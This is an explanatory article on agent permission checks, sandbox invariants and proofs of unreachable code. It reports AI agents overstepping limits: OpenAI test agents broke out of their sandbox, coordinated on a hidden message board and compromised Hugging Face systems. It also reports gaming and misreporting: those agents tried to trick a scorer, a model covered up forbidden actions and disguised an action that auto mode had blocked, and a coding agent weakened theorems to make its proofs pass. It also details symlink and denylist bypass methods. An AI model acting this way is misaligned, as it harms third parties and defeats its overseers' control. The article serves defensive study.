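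Claude Code's order of permission checks has an exception for "mods", add-ons that users can install to answer permission questions after the hooks have run. Anthropic states that a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, unless an organisation manages the machine's settings or the user has signed in with a business account. A developer's assumption that no call matching a deny rule can run is therefore correct only on some machines.

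A check can also come too late. When a user first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, because a project can contain settings that run programs. Rashidi describes two flaws that could take effect before the user answered. One, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111, allowed code from the project to run. The other, fixed in version 2.0.65, could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys.

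Claude Code now applies a project's allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

### What the scaffold checked and what then happened

By one measure, the most serious of the four faults involved two components that each worked as intended alone. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from writing outside the project. The sandbox does not cover the built-in editing tools. The permission check keeps those tools within the project unless the user agrees to let them edit elsewhere.

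OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) describes how a command and an editing tool in Claude Code could together write files outside the project, though neither could do so alone. The flaw, CVE-2026-39861, involved symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect a program to another location. The sandbox let programs create links inside the project that led outside it. If Claude Code later wrote to a path that passed through such a link, the file ended up outside the project and the user saw no prompt.

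The file-tool example has the same weakness if the check decides whether a write is inside the project by reading the path in the request. If that path looks internal but leads outside the project, branch 2 allows the write, and the scaffold performs it even though branch 3 was meant to refuse such writes.

Two sound arguments can fail together. To see how, let *s* be the current state of the file system, and let *r(p, s)* be the location that the path *p* resolves to in that state.

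- The sandboxed program writes only inside the project.
- The editing tool accepts only paths *p* inside the project, and *r(p, s)* is also inside the project as long as *s* contains no link leading out.

Creating a link counts as a write inside the project, so the first statement permits it. But the new link changes *s*, so the condition in the second statement no longer holds. The editing tool was safe under its assumed conditions, but the sandboxed program was allowed to change them. Testing each component separately would not have revealed the problem.

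OSV lists the flaw's severity as 10.0 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring method and 7.7 under version 4. To exploit it reliably, an attacker first had to get untrusted text into the model's context and get the model to run a command. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64.

For links, Claude Code currently checks both the requested path and the location it leads to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If Claude Code cannot work out where a path leads, its tools for reading and editing files block the operation. When a tool opens a file after approval, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

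That last step deals with a problem that security researchers call time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. This can happen without a link. Until version 2.1.110 of Claude Code, a hook that handled permission requests could change a tool call, and the scaffold did not check the changed call against the deny rules, so it could run a call that the check had not approved. The rules themselves can also be out of date. According to the Anthropic changelog, allow rules that an administrator had removed once stayed in force until the program restarted.

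The gap can also open between two tool calls, when the model reads something in one and relies on it in the next. For example, an agent might find a free calendar slot and then book it after somebody else has taken it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench to measure this weakness. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work. They removed the tasks designed to test malicious instructions and those needing fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found a possible flaw of this kind in 56.

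The researchers tried three defences, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since replaced:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases when given the correct sequences, and 14% when given the agent's own plans.
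- Combining a risky pair of calls into one operation left less time for anything to change between them.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the average time between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The fall from 12% to 8% is small, from about eight of the 66 tasks to about five. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that the researchers found by hand, which would be 83% of the tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference, but the percentages may count only the flaws that the monitor detected. Its 14% detection rate would catch about eight of the 55, which is 12% of 66. The shorter gap is a clearer result, though it only makes an unwanted change less likely.

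*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) finds the same problem within a single step of a web-browsing agent, because a page can change after the agent chooses what to click but before the click takes effect. Rashidi argues that researchers have studied these gaps separately from flaws in the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, although both come from software acting on a state it has not properly confirmed.

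### Lists of forbidden commands

Many agents try to prevent harm with a denylist, a list of commands the agent must not run. The scaffold compares each command with the list and continues if it finds no match. This protects the user only if the list covers every way of writing a command that has the forbidden effect. Shell languages offer many ways to write the same command, so the "no match" branch receives both harmless commands and harmful ones the author did not think of.

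Rashidi reports results from ShellSieve, an automated system that tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub. It used a language model to propose ways around each list and tried them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of weakness. A survey in June 2026 also found command filters inadequate in ten of eleven open-source agents.

An allowlist names the commands that an agent may run without asking. Allowlists tend to fail in the safer direction, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, but they can also be too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved rules allowing general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing any command.

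Anthropic tells users not to treat a deny rule for a shell command as a security boundary, because the rule covers only the way the model usually writes the command. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for restrictions that don't depend on a command's wording.

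## Sandbox boundaries that were believed closed

Sandbox designers assume that no sequence of permitted actions leads outside the sandbox, an assumption much like the one in the comment on branch 4. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found such a sequence and broke into another company's systems.

### A claim about every sequence of actions

The state of a sandbox changes as the agent works, so designers have to consider sequences of actions rather than one input and one state. Let *R* be the set of states the agent can reach through any sequence of permitted actions. Let *O* be the set of states in which the agent can affect something outside the sandbox. The sandbox is closed if *R* and *O* have no states in common.

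An agent with 20 permitted actions has about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences, too many to check one at a time. Designers instead look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted action keeps true, so no sequence of those actions can make it false. The argument fails if the designers overlook an action, as happened with symbolic links in Claude Code.

The state must also include every service that answers the agent's requests. An agent with no internet connection of its own may still be able to reach the internet through a service that has one. To rule this out, the designer has to show that the service, which somebody else usually wrote, will never do more for the agent than its intended job. If several sandboxes share the service, one agent can also change what another agent finds there.

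### The package service

The tests used ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a security flaw into a working attack. The paper introducing it appeared on 11 May 2026, according to the programmer Willison (2026). OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes without direct internet access. Since agents often need to install software packages, OpenAI hosted an internal package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

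In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that the service let agents install packages without contacting public sites themselves. The network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to forbidden destinations, and to keep a model's network activity visible. OpenAI says the controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

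The sandbox was closed only if agents could do nothing but fetch packages from the service. Their ordinary access also let them leave data there for other agents to read, and they used the service as an improvised message board without needing any software flaw. The service also had flaws that OpenAI and JFrog didn't know about, and these gave agents a route to the public internet.

### From the first warnings to containment

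OpenAI's report gives these dates, all in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message in the service asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; at about this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
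| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; responders discover the compromise and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt service and reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
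| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

The first attempt, on 8 May, came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. By the end of June, responders knew that agents were using the service to communicate and move around the network, but incident response leaders did not yet see why the message board mattered. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier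 response.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July blocked the paths that responders had found, but the service still connected the agents indirectly to the internet. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the repair worked. Another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and found that the intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face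 the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began stopping the test runs eleven days after its agents had regained internet access.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their study mostly covers 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, though they say they note any important removal in the text. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the public record of the warnings in May and June depends on OpenAI's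 account.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A designer who judged the boundary by asking why an agent would cross it would probably not have thought of that reason.

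### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators had suspected that some were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

The difference suggests that agents are more likely to test a boundary when their task is unsolvable. An agent usually finishes a solvable task by permitted means and stops. If the task is unsolvable, the agent runs out of permitted means and, if it has a large budget and rarely gives up, starts trying other things. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, than its public products allow, and agents with more tokens were more likely to end up on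 the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

Training had also made this behaviour more common. A model that completed a training task by exploiting its surroundings sometimes received the same reward as for an honest solution, which taught it to do so again. OpenAI's later review found that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Agents were becoming likely to try a wider range of things at the boundary, even where nobody had changed it.

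An ordinary software test would have missed most of this. Testers tend to choose tasks that work, because they learn little about the product from a broken one. For a sandbox, the broken tasks are the ones that matter, and at OpenAI's scale some are bound to be included by accident, as the spreadsheet task of 8 May was.

### What the missing safeguards change

OpenAI ran the evaluation with certain safeguards disabled to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, the products' filters for blocking dangerous cybersecurity work, or the second model that reviews risky tool calls. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

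After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with production ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. Preliminary experiments with Codex, its coding agent, gave a similar result. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

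The incident therefore can't show how often OpenAI's products would behave this way, and the hundredfold figure is a good reason to think they would do so far less often. However, OpenAI reports the reduction without the underlying rates, and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It also designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

The boundary still needed to hold under these conditions, because OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards on the understanding that the sandbox would contain whatever the models did.

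### Rare events and repeated attempts

People often defend a boundary by pointing out that nobody has crossed it in normal use. The weakness of this argument is easy to calculate. Suppose that a single attempt reaches a state outside the sandbox with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

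*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

A developer who watches 1,000 sessions will almost certainly see nothing wrong, while an organisation that runs 100,000 has a 63% chance of at least one breach. The chance is not 100% because some sets of 100,000 sessions contain two or more breaches and others contain none. Cutting *p* a hundredfold lowers the chance over 100,000 sessions to about 1%, but over ten million sessions it is 63% again.

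*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues, by the same reasoning, that anyone who deploys a model for a million ordinary queries must allow for the one-in-a-million query. It proposes estimating such dangers from a much smaller test, by taking the ten test queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour and extending their trend to larger numbers of queries. The paper cautions that these forecasts depend on which queries happened to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to capture the extreme cases. The method also suits a steady stream of similar queries better than agents that change their approach when something fails.

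Real attempts are seldom independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be lower or higher than the formula suggests. If "1 in 100,000" reflects doubt about whether any way out exists, repetition adds little, because without a way out every attempt fails. But if attempts build on one another, the chance can rise much faster. Suppose a way out takes two discoveries, the second possible only after the first, and an agent has a 1 in 316 chance of making each in a given attempt. An agent that starts from nothing has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making both in one attempt. If agents record the first discovery for others to use, they need on average about 316 attempts for the first and 316 for the second, or 632 in all.

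The message board let agents share discoveries this way. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. They judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 8 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at three million GPU hours, which is more than 340 years on a single GPU.

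### The Mythos test

Three months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had described a sandbox escape in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group of users. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. Anthropic had intended the computer to reach only a small number of chosen services. The model found a way to the wider internet and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

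Because the user had told the model to escape, the test is better evidence about the boundary than about whether the model would try to escape unprompted, for which it is poor evidence. Here too, designers had allowed a few connections for good reasons and believed they led nowhere else. Anthropic points out that the model did not escape completely. The model itself ran on a separate system, and during the test it showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numbers needed to copy it) or any of Anthropic's internal services.

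Outside testers found that an early version of the model was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound on the model's ability because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

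Anthropic's experience also shows that a low measured rate can mislead. Its automated monitoring found clear cases of the early versions covering up a forbidden action in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other settings, such as where the opportunity for a cover-up is more obvious. Its regular behavioural tests had not revealed how serious the problem could be, because they poorly reproduced the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behaviour occurred.

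A refusal did not always prevent further attempts, either. In one case, Claude Code's auto mode blocked an action, and an early version of the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same action. A further check stopped the second attempt. When a scaffold returns a refusal to the model and lets it continue, developers should expect that the next call may be another attempt.

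### Were these just unknown software flaws?

JFrog describes the flaws in its product as previously unknown, and it has since fixed them. One could therefore argue that the OpenAI incident has little to do with misjudged guard conditions, because OpenAI's engineers reasoned correctly about their sandbox and another company's component failed. The argument has some force, since nobody could have found a flaw in JFrog's code by rereading OpenAI's network rules.

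But the engineers' reasoning was correct only if the package service had no flaw that an agent could find and use. If they had written that assumption down, it would have looked doubtful for any large networked program. It was especially doubtful here because ExploitGym measures how well agents exploit flaws. The engineers could have allowed for a possible flaw without knowing of a specific one.

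The order of events also counts against the objection. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the service. When the evaluations resumed two days later, the engineers could not have known which flaw the agents would find next, but they had strong evidence that the agents could find one. The objection also does not apply to the message board, which let agents pool their discoveries and did not depend on a flaw.

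Some outside critics blame the design. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI isolated its agents and then gave all of them access to one shared component with a network connection, a mistake that security engineers have known about for decades. Keirstead, a security expert quoted by the technology news site The Stack, says that agents should have asked an outside operator for packages and received them in a read-only location. He also asks why the environment had any route out. Read-only delivery would have removed both the message board and the path to the internet, but it would have slowed work whenever an agent needed something new. OpenAI says that some of its research needed packages or web access, but that doesn't explain why an evaluation of attacking skills needed a live connection to the same service as everything else.

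Keirstead also suspected that nobody was monitoring the environment, but according to OpenAI's report, the company's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The 27 June alert gave people evidence that the boundary was open, but they misinterpreted it and let the run continue.

### Rechecking the invariant

OpenAI concludes that establishing security guarantees and invariants once is not enough. Production systems change quickly, and gaps appear through simple error, through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or because somebody alters a system without realising that security depends on it. The colleague who added rename to the file tool made the last kind of mistake. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their most important invariants.

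To do this, an organisation first needs an invariant that a test could show to be false. "The package service is safe" is too vague. A better invariant is that nothing running in the sandbox can cause a connection to an address outside an approved list, directly or through another service. The indirect case matters most because OpenAI's agents had no direct connection. OpenAI has since restricted both direct and indirect routes, and added overlapping controls in case one fails.

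A single successful attack proves that the sandbox can be escaped, but even 1,000 failed attacks could easily miss a way out that only one attempt in 100,000 finds. For failed attacks to be good evidence that the sandbox is closed, testers have to search about as hard as the agents will in use. They need to give a model at least as capable as those agents some tasks it can't solve, a large budget, and a way to pass on what it learns. They also need to repeat the search when a more capable model arrives, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

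## Proving that a branch cannot run

Unlike a series of failed attacks, a proof can cover every case, including those nobody would think to try. Programmers can often prove that a branch is unreachable, and AI has recently made such proofs much less work. But no method works for every program, and a proof covers only the cases that its assumptions allow.

### Why no method works for every program

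Take any program *P* and any input *I*, and build a new program around them:

```
1  run P on I
2  then run branch B
```

If a program first runs another program, *P*, on a given input and then enters branch B, B runs exactly when *P* finishes. A tool that could decide whether any branch in any program is reachable could therefore also decide whether any program finishes on any input. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no tool can do this.

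Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill explain why in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022). Suppose a function called *halts* takes a program and an input and always correctly reports whether the program finishes on that input. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes another program's text as input and uses *halts* to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. *D* loops forever if the program would finish and stops if it would not.

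When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *halts* returns yes and stops if *halts* returns no, so *halts* is wrong either way. Therefore *halts* cannot exist, and neither can the tool that decides reachability.

The argument assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could check them all. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

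It is harder to prove that a branch cannot run than to prove that it can. Bagnara and colleagues point out that if a program finishes, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of waiting will show that a program never finishes. Similarly, a branch could still run even if it has not run for a year.

The argument rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A procedure that may also answer "don't know" can be right about a great many programs. Some tools never give that third answer, so they have to either report the undecided cases as faults or leave them out. Leaving them out misses real faults, which makes a tool unsuitable for safety work, while reporting them all raises false alarms, and too many of those make it useless in practice.

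### A coding standard that forbids unreachable code

MISRA C is a set of rules for writing critical software in C. It began in the car industry in 1998 and is now used in other industries too. Rule 2.1 of the 2012 edition forbids unreachable code, meaning code that cannot run unless the program has already broken the rules of C, partly because such code suggests a mistake in the program's logic. A project that keeps such code must record a formal deviation.

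Bagnara and colleagues count 37 undecidable rules among the standard's 158, including Rule 2.1, which forbids unreachable code. A tool that examines code without running it can find some violations, such as a function that nothing calls or a condition that is always false, but it cannot generally show that all the other code is reachable. Tests can show that a project complies if they execute every statement at least once. The tests must run the whole system on inputs it could really receive, because a test of one function on its own can supply a value that the rest of the program would never pass to it.

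In the file-tool example, a test of the permission check alone could make branch 4 run by passing it an invented operation. A test of the whole scaffold could not, as long as the tool offers only reads and writes, because the scaffold discards any other operation before the check. Under Rule 2.1 the programmer would have had to delete the branch or explain in writing why it was there. That explanation would probably have included the unrecorded assumption that the tool offers only reads and writes.

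The rule suits protective code less well. A branch that refuses any call the check doesn't recognise is also unreachable if the rest of the program is correct, but it is well worth keeping. Developers can keep it under a formal deviation from the rule, which requires some paperwork.

Tests cannot do the opposite job of showing that a dangerous branch never runs. For that, programmers have three main methods of proof.

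### Covering more cases than can occur

The exact set of values that a program can produce may be impossible to compute. A tool can instead compute a larger set that is known to contain the exact one, a technique called over-approximation. If no value in the larger set reaches the branch, the branch cannot run.

Interval analysis is a simple version that records only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. Suppose a scaffold divides a budget of ten tool calls between reads and writes:

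```
1  reads  = a whole number from 0 to 10
2  writes = 10 - reads
3  if writes > 10:             branch A
4  if reads + writes > 10:     branch B
```

Neither branch can run. After line 1, the interval for *reads* is 0 to 10. On line 2, *writes* is smallest when *reads* is 10 and largest when *reads* is 0, so its interval is also 0 to 10. Branch A runs only if *writes* is above 10, so the analysis proves it is unreachable.

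For branch B, the analysis adds the two intervals and gets 0 to 20. Since 20 is more than 10, it reports that B might run. This is a false alarm, because the sum is always 10. The analysis kept the range of each variable but discarded the fact that *writes* is low whenever *reads* is high. A more detailed analysis could track that relation and prove that B cannot run, but it would need more time and memory.

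If the analysis finds that a branch cannot run, that is a proof as long as the starting intervals are right, but an alarm does not prove that the branch can run. For example, if another part of the scaffold can set *reads* to −1, *writes* can become 11 and branch A can run.

### Searching up to a limit

Bounded model checking examines exact executions, but only up to a fixed length. The tool writes out the body of each loop a set number of times and turns the result into a logical formula. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any solution gives an input that reaches the branch. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no execution within the limit reaches the branch.

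Consider a scaffold that repeats a check that failed to finish:

```
1  tries = 0
2  while the check has not finished and tries < 3:
3      run the check again and add 1 to tries
4  if tries = 3:     branch C
5  if tries > 3:     branch D
```

With a limit of two passes through the loop, *tries* can only be 0, 1 or 2 at line 4, so the solver finds no way to reach C or D. This result is misleading for branch C, because a third pass reaches it.

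To avoid this mistake, the tool must also check whether any execution could start another pass after the limit. After two passes *tries* is 2, so a third pass is possible and the result covers only executions of at most two passes. With a limit of three, the solver finds an execution that reaches C and none that reaches D. A fourth pass would require *tries* to be 3 and also less than 3, which is impossible, so the limit covers every execution and branch D is unreachable.

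Some loops fail this extra check whatever the limit. For example, a scaffold's main loop runs until the user ends the session, so a search of 100 passes would miss a branch that first runs on pass 101. A bounded search can still find faults. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) cites Alive2, a bounded tool that found 121 cases where LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, did not preserve a program's behaviour.

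### Finding an invariant

An invariant can cover a loop that has no maximum length. Suppose a scaffold keeps three counts of its questions to the user:

```
at the start:         asked = 0, answered = 0, waiting = 0
on a new question:    add 1 to asked and 1 to waiting
on an answer:         if waiting > 0, subtract 1 from waiting
                      and add 1 to answered
after each step:      if answered > asked:    branch E
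```

To prove that branch E never runs, the programmer looks for a statement *I* about the state *s* that meets three conditions, where ⇒ means "implies" and *s′* is the state after one more step:

- *Start(s)* ⇒ *I(s)*: the statement is true at the start.
- *I(s)* and *Step(s, s′)* ⇒ *I(s′)*: each step preserves it.
- *I(s)* ⇒ not *Branch(s)*: it excludes the branch.

The obvious candidate, that *answered* is never more than *asked*, is true at the start and excludes branch E, but the steps don't preserve it. If all three counts were 1, the candidate would hold until an answer raised *answered* to 2 while *asked* stayed at 1. The candidate doesn't exclude the state where all three counts are 1, even though the program never reaches it.

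The proof works with a stronger statement: *asked* equals *answered* plus *waiting*, and *waiting* is never negative. At the start, all three are 0. A new question adds 1 to both *asked* and *waiting*. An answer moves 1 from *waiting* to *answered*, but only when *waiting* is above zero, so the sum stays the same and *waiting* never drops below zero. Therefore *answered* can't exceed *asked*, however long the session lasts.

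Finding the stronger invariant takes some insight, and no procedure can find one for every program. Checking it is much easier because each condition concerns at most one step, so a person, a program or a language model can propose the invariant, as long as a reliable checker confirms it. A model's unchecked opinion that a path is impossible is much weaker evidence. If a colleague later lets users cancel questions, the programmer needs to check only that the new step preserves the invariant.

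### The file-tool check as a formula

The file-tool check has no loops, so a single formula can describe it. Let *k* be the kind of operation, and let *i* be true if the path is inside the project. Branch 4 runs when the first three guards are all false, which gives this condition:

*B* = (*k* ≠ read) and not (*k* = write and *i*) and not (*k* = write and not *i*)

The author assumed that every call is a read or a write:

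*A* = (*k* = read) or (*k* = write)

The author can now ask a solver for values that make both *A* and *B* true. The assumption allows only three combinations, and each makes part of *B* false:

| *k* | *i* | The part of *B* that is false |
|---|---|---|
| read | true or false | *k* ≠ read |
| write | true | not (*k* = write and *i*) |
| write | false | not (*k* = write and not *i*) |

No values satisfy both formulas, so the solver reports that the combination is unsatisfiable. This proves that branch 4 is unreachable under assumption *A*.

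When the colleague adds the rename operation, the assumption has to become:

*A′* = (*k* = read) or (*k* = write) or (*k* = rename)

The solver now returns *k* = rename, with *i* either true or false. This counterexample is a call that reaches branch 4, and the programmer can turn it directly into a test.

The first proof was valid, but assumption *A* became false once the tool offered a third operation, rename. If the author had typed *A* in by hand, rerunning the proof would still have shown that the branch could not run. It is safer to generate *A* from the list the scaffold uses to decide which operations to accept. Adding rename to that list would then change the formula, and the counterexample would appear before release.

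The formula also assumes that *i* is either true or false. A real scaffold may be unable to work out where a path leads, and if its code represents that outcome as a third value, the formula must include that value too.

### Proofs from contradictory assumptions

Suppose the team updates the assumptions carelessly. One file still states that every call is a read or a write, while another, written for the new operation, states that the call is a rename. No call satisfies both statements. If somebody checks whether branch 4 is reachable, the solver correctly reports that the formulas have no solution. It would report the same about branch 1, which runs every time the agent reads a file.

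*A* and *B* may have no common solution because *A* excludes *B*, or because *A* has no solution of its own. Logicians call a proof vacuous in the second case. Grigore notes in *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (2010) that contradictory axioms let anyone derive anything, even with sound rules of reasoning.

A programmer can test for this by asking the solver to satisfy *A* alone. If there is no solution, the assumptions contradict each other. But this test can miss assumptions that are consistent but too narrow. For example, the assumption that every call is a read has a solution, but it makes branches 2, 3 and 4 all appear unreachable. It is therefore better to ask the solver whether each branch that ought to run is reachable. If the assumptions rule out ordinary writes, finding branch 4 unreachable under them is very weak evidence that it cannot run.

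To prove that a branch cannot run, programmers can insert the statement "assert false" in it and run a program verifier, a tool that checks code against a written specification. The assertion fails whenever execution reaches it, so the verifier accepts it only if no execution reaches that point under the stated assumptions.

Inserting the statement everywhere by hand is tedious, but Grigore developed a much faster way to check a whole program. The analysis can reveal contradictory specifications, dead code, and faults in the verifier's translation of the program. A case study with ESC/Java, a verifier for Java programs, covered 217 classes with 1,890 methods and found about 50 issues, or roughly one for every 38 methods. Some issues of this type are ordinary dead code, so the figure is not a count of vacuous proofs. It still suggests that experienced users of these tools should run the check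 routinely.

### Compilers that a coding agent wrote and proved

Until recently, proofs about whole programs took experts years. In 2026, Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT and the National University of Singapore, supervised Claude Code as it wrote a compiler called Axon and proved that the compiler's output behaves like the source program. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports that this took 34 days. The agent worked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. About 31,000 of the project's 38,000 lines state and prove theorems. Rinard did not read the code that the proofs covered.

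Some of the faults would be familiar to anyone who writes permission checks. When the agent wrote the code for copying decimal numbers, it forgot one combination, and a proof that had to cover every combination failed until the agent added it. The file-tool check had a similar gap for the rename operation. A test found another fault, before any proof did, in the guard that the compiler adds to stop programs from reading past the end of an array. The guard made the right comparison but then branched on an unrelated value.

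When a proof was difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof blank and argued that this was acceptable. A blank is easy to find because Lean requires the author to mark it with a special word. An added assumption is harder to notice because the proof is still valid. Lean can check the proof, but people still have to read what the theorem states.

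A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy all the theorems about its output, because it would produce none. Rinard therefore also proved that Axon produces output for every well-formed program.

#### Errors underneath valid proofs

Axon's proofs describe how the compiled program runs on a mathematical model of the processor. Neither the model nor the code that prints the instructions as text had been proved correct. Rinard had the agent generate random sequences of instructions, run them in the model and on a real machine, and compare the results. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a fault. These faults came from a few underlying errors, and the agent repaired five in all. None of the next 4,600 sequences exposed another fault.

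One of the errors made a conditional branch test the wrong register, a small storage slot in the processor. The real machine could therefore take a different branch from the model, so proving that a branch never runs in the model would not have guaranteed that it never runs on the machine. The 82% came from random sequences that deliberately included extreme values, so it is not the failure rate of ordinary programs.

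#### A checker that was too strict about unreachable code

Each time one of Axon's optimizations changes a program to make it faster, it also produces a certificate, which lists invariants and matches the steps of the new program to those of the old one. A checker then accepts or rejects the certificate. Axon does not prove that its optimizations are always correct, but the checker has been proven correct, so a faulty optimization can't do any harm. For example, one optimization wrongly treated a variable set to a constant inside a loop as having that value throughout the loop. The checker rejected its certificate for a loop that set the same variable to several constants.

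The checker also had a fault. It tested the invariants at every point in the program, including points that no execution could reach. The certificates contained no invariants for those points, so the tests failed and the checker rejected correct certificates. Axon then discarded the optimization, which reduced speed but did not affect correctness.

The repair was riskier than the fault because it made the checker identify and skip unreachable points, and a mistake there could have made it skip a test that mattered. The agent therefore had to prove that the checker never skips a reachable point. It added 31 lines of ordinary code and 196 lines of proof and specification, and Rinard describes this as the largest repair of that round of testing.

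#### What a full proof costs

Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, measured how much more work it takes to prove an optimization correct in every case than to check each result. The agent wrote three optimizations in both ways:

| Optimization | Agent's time, checking each result | Agent's time, full proof | Lines of proof added |
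|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unreachable code | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 4,348 |
| Also remove unused assignments | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 8,158 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 6,131 |

A full proof took 8 to 20 times as long as checking. The ratio falls to about four if the time for checking includes the time spent improving the checker, and other optimizations can also use those improvements.

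The agent again took shortcuts to make the proofs easier. In its first proved version of the optimization that removes unreachable code, it replaced each unreachable instruction with one that stops the program, rather than deleting it. It then added a test that runs during compilation instead of proving that its search for reachable code was correct. Rinard told it to undo both shortcuts.

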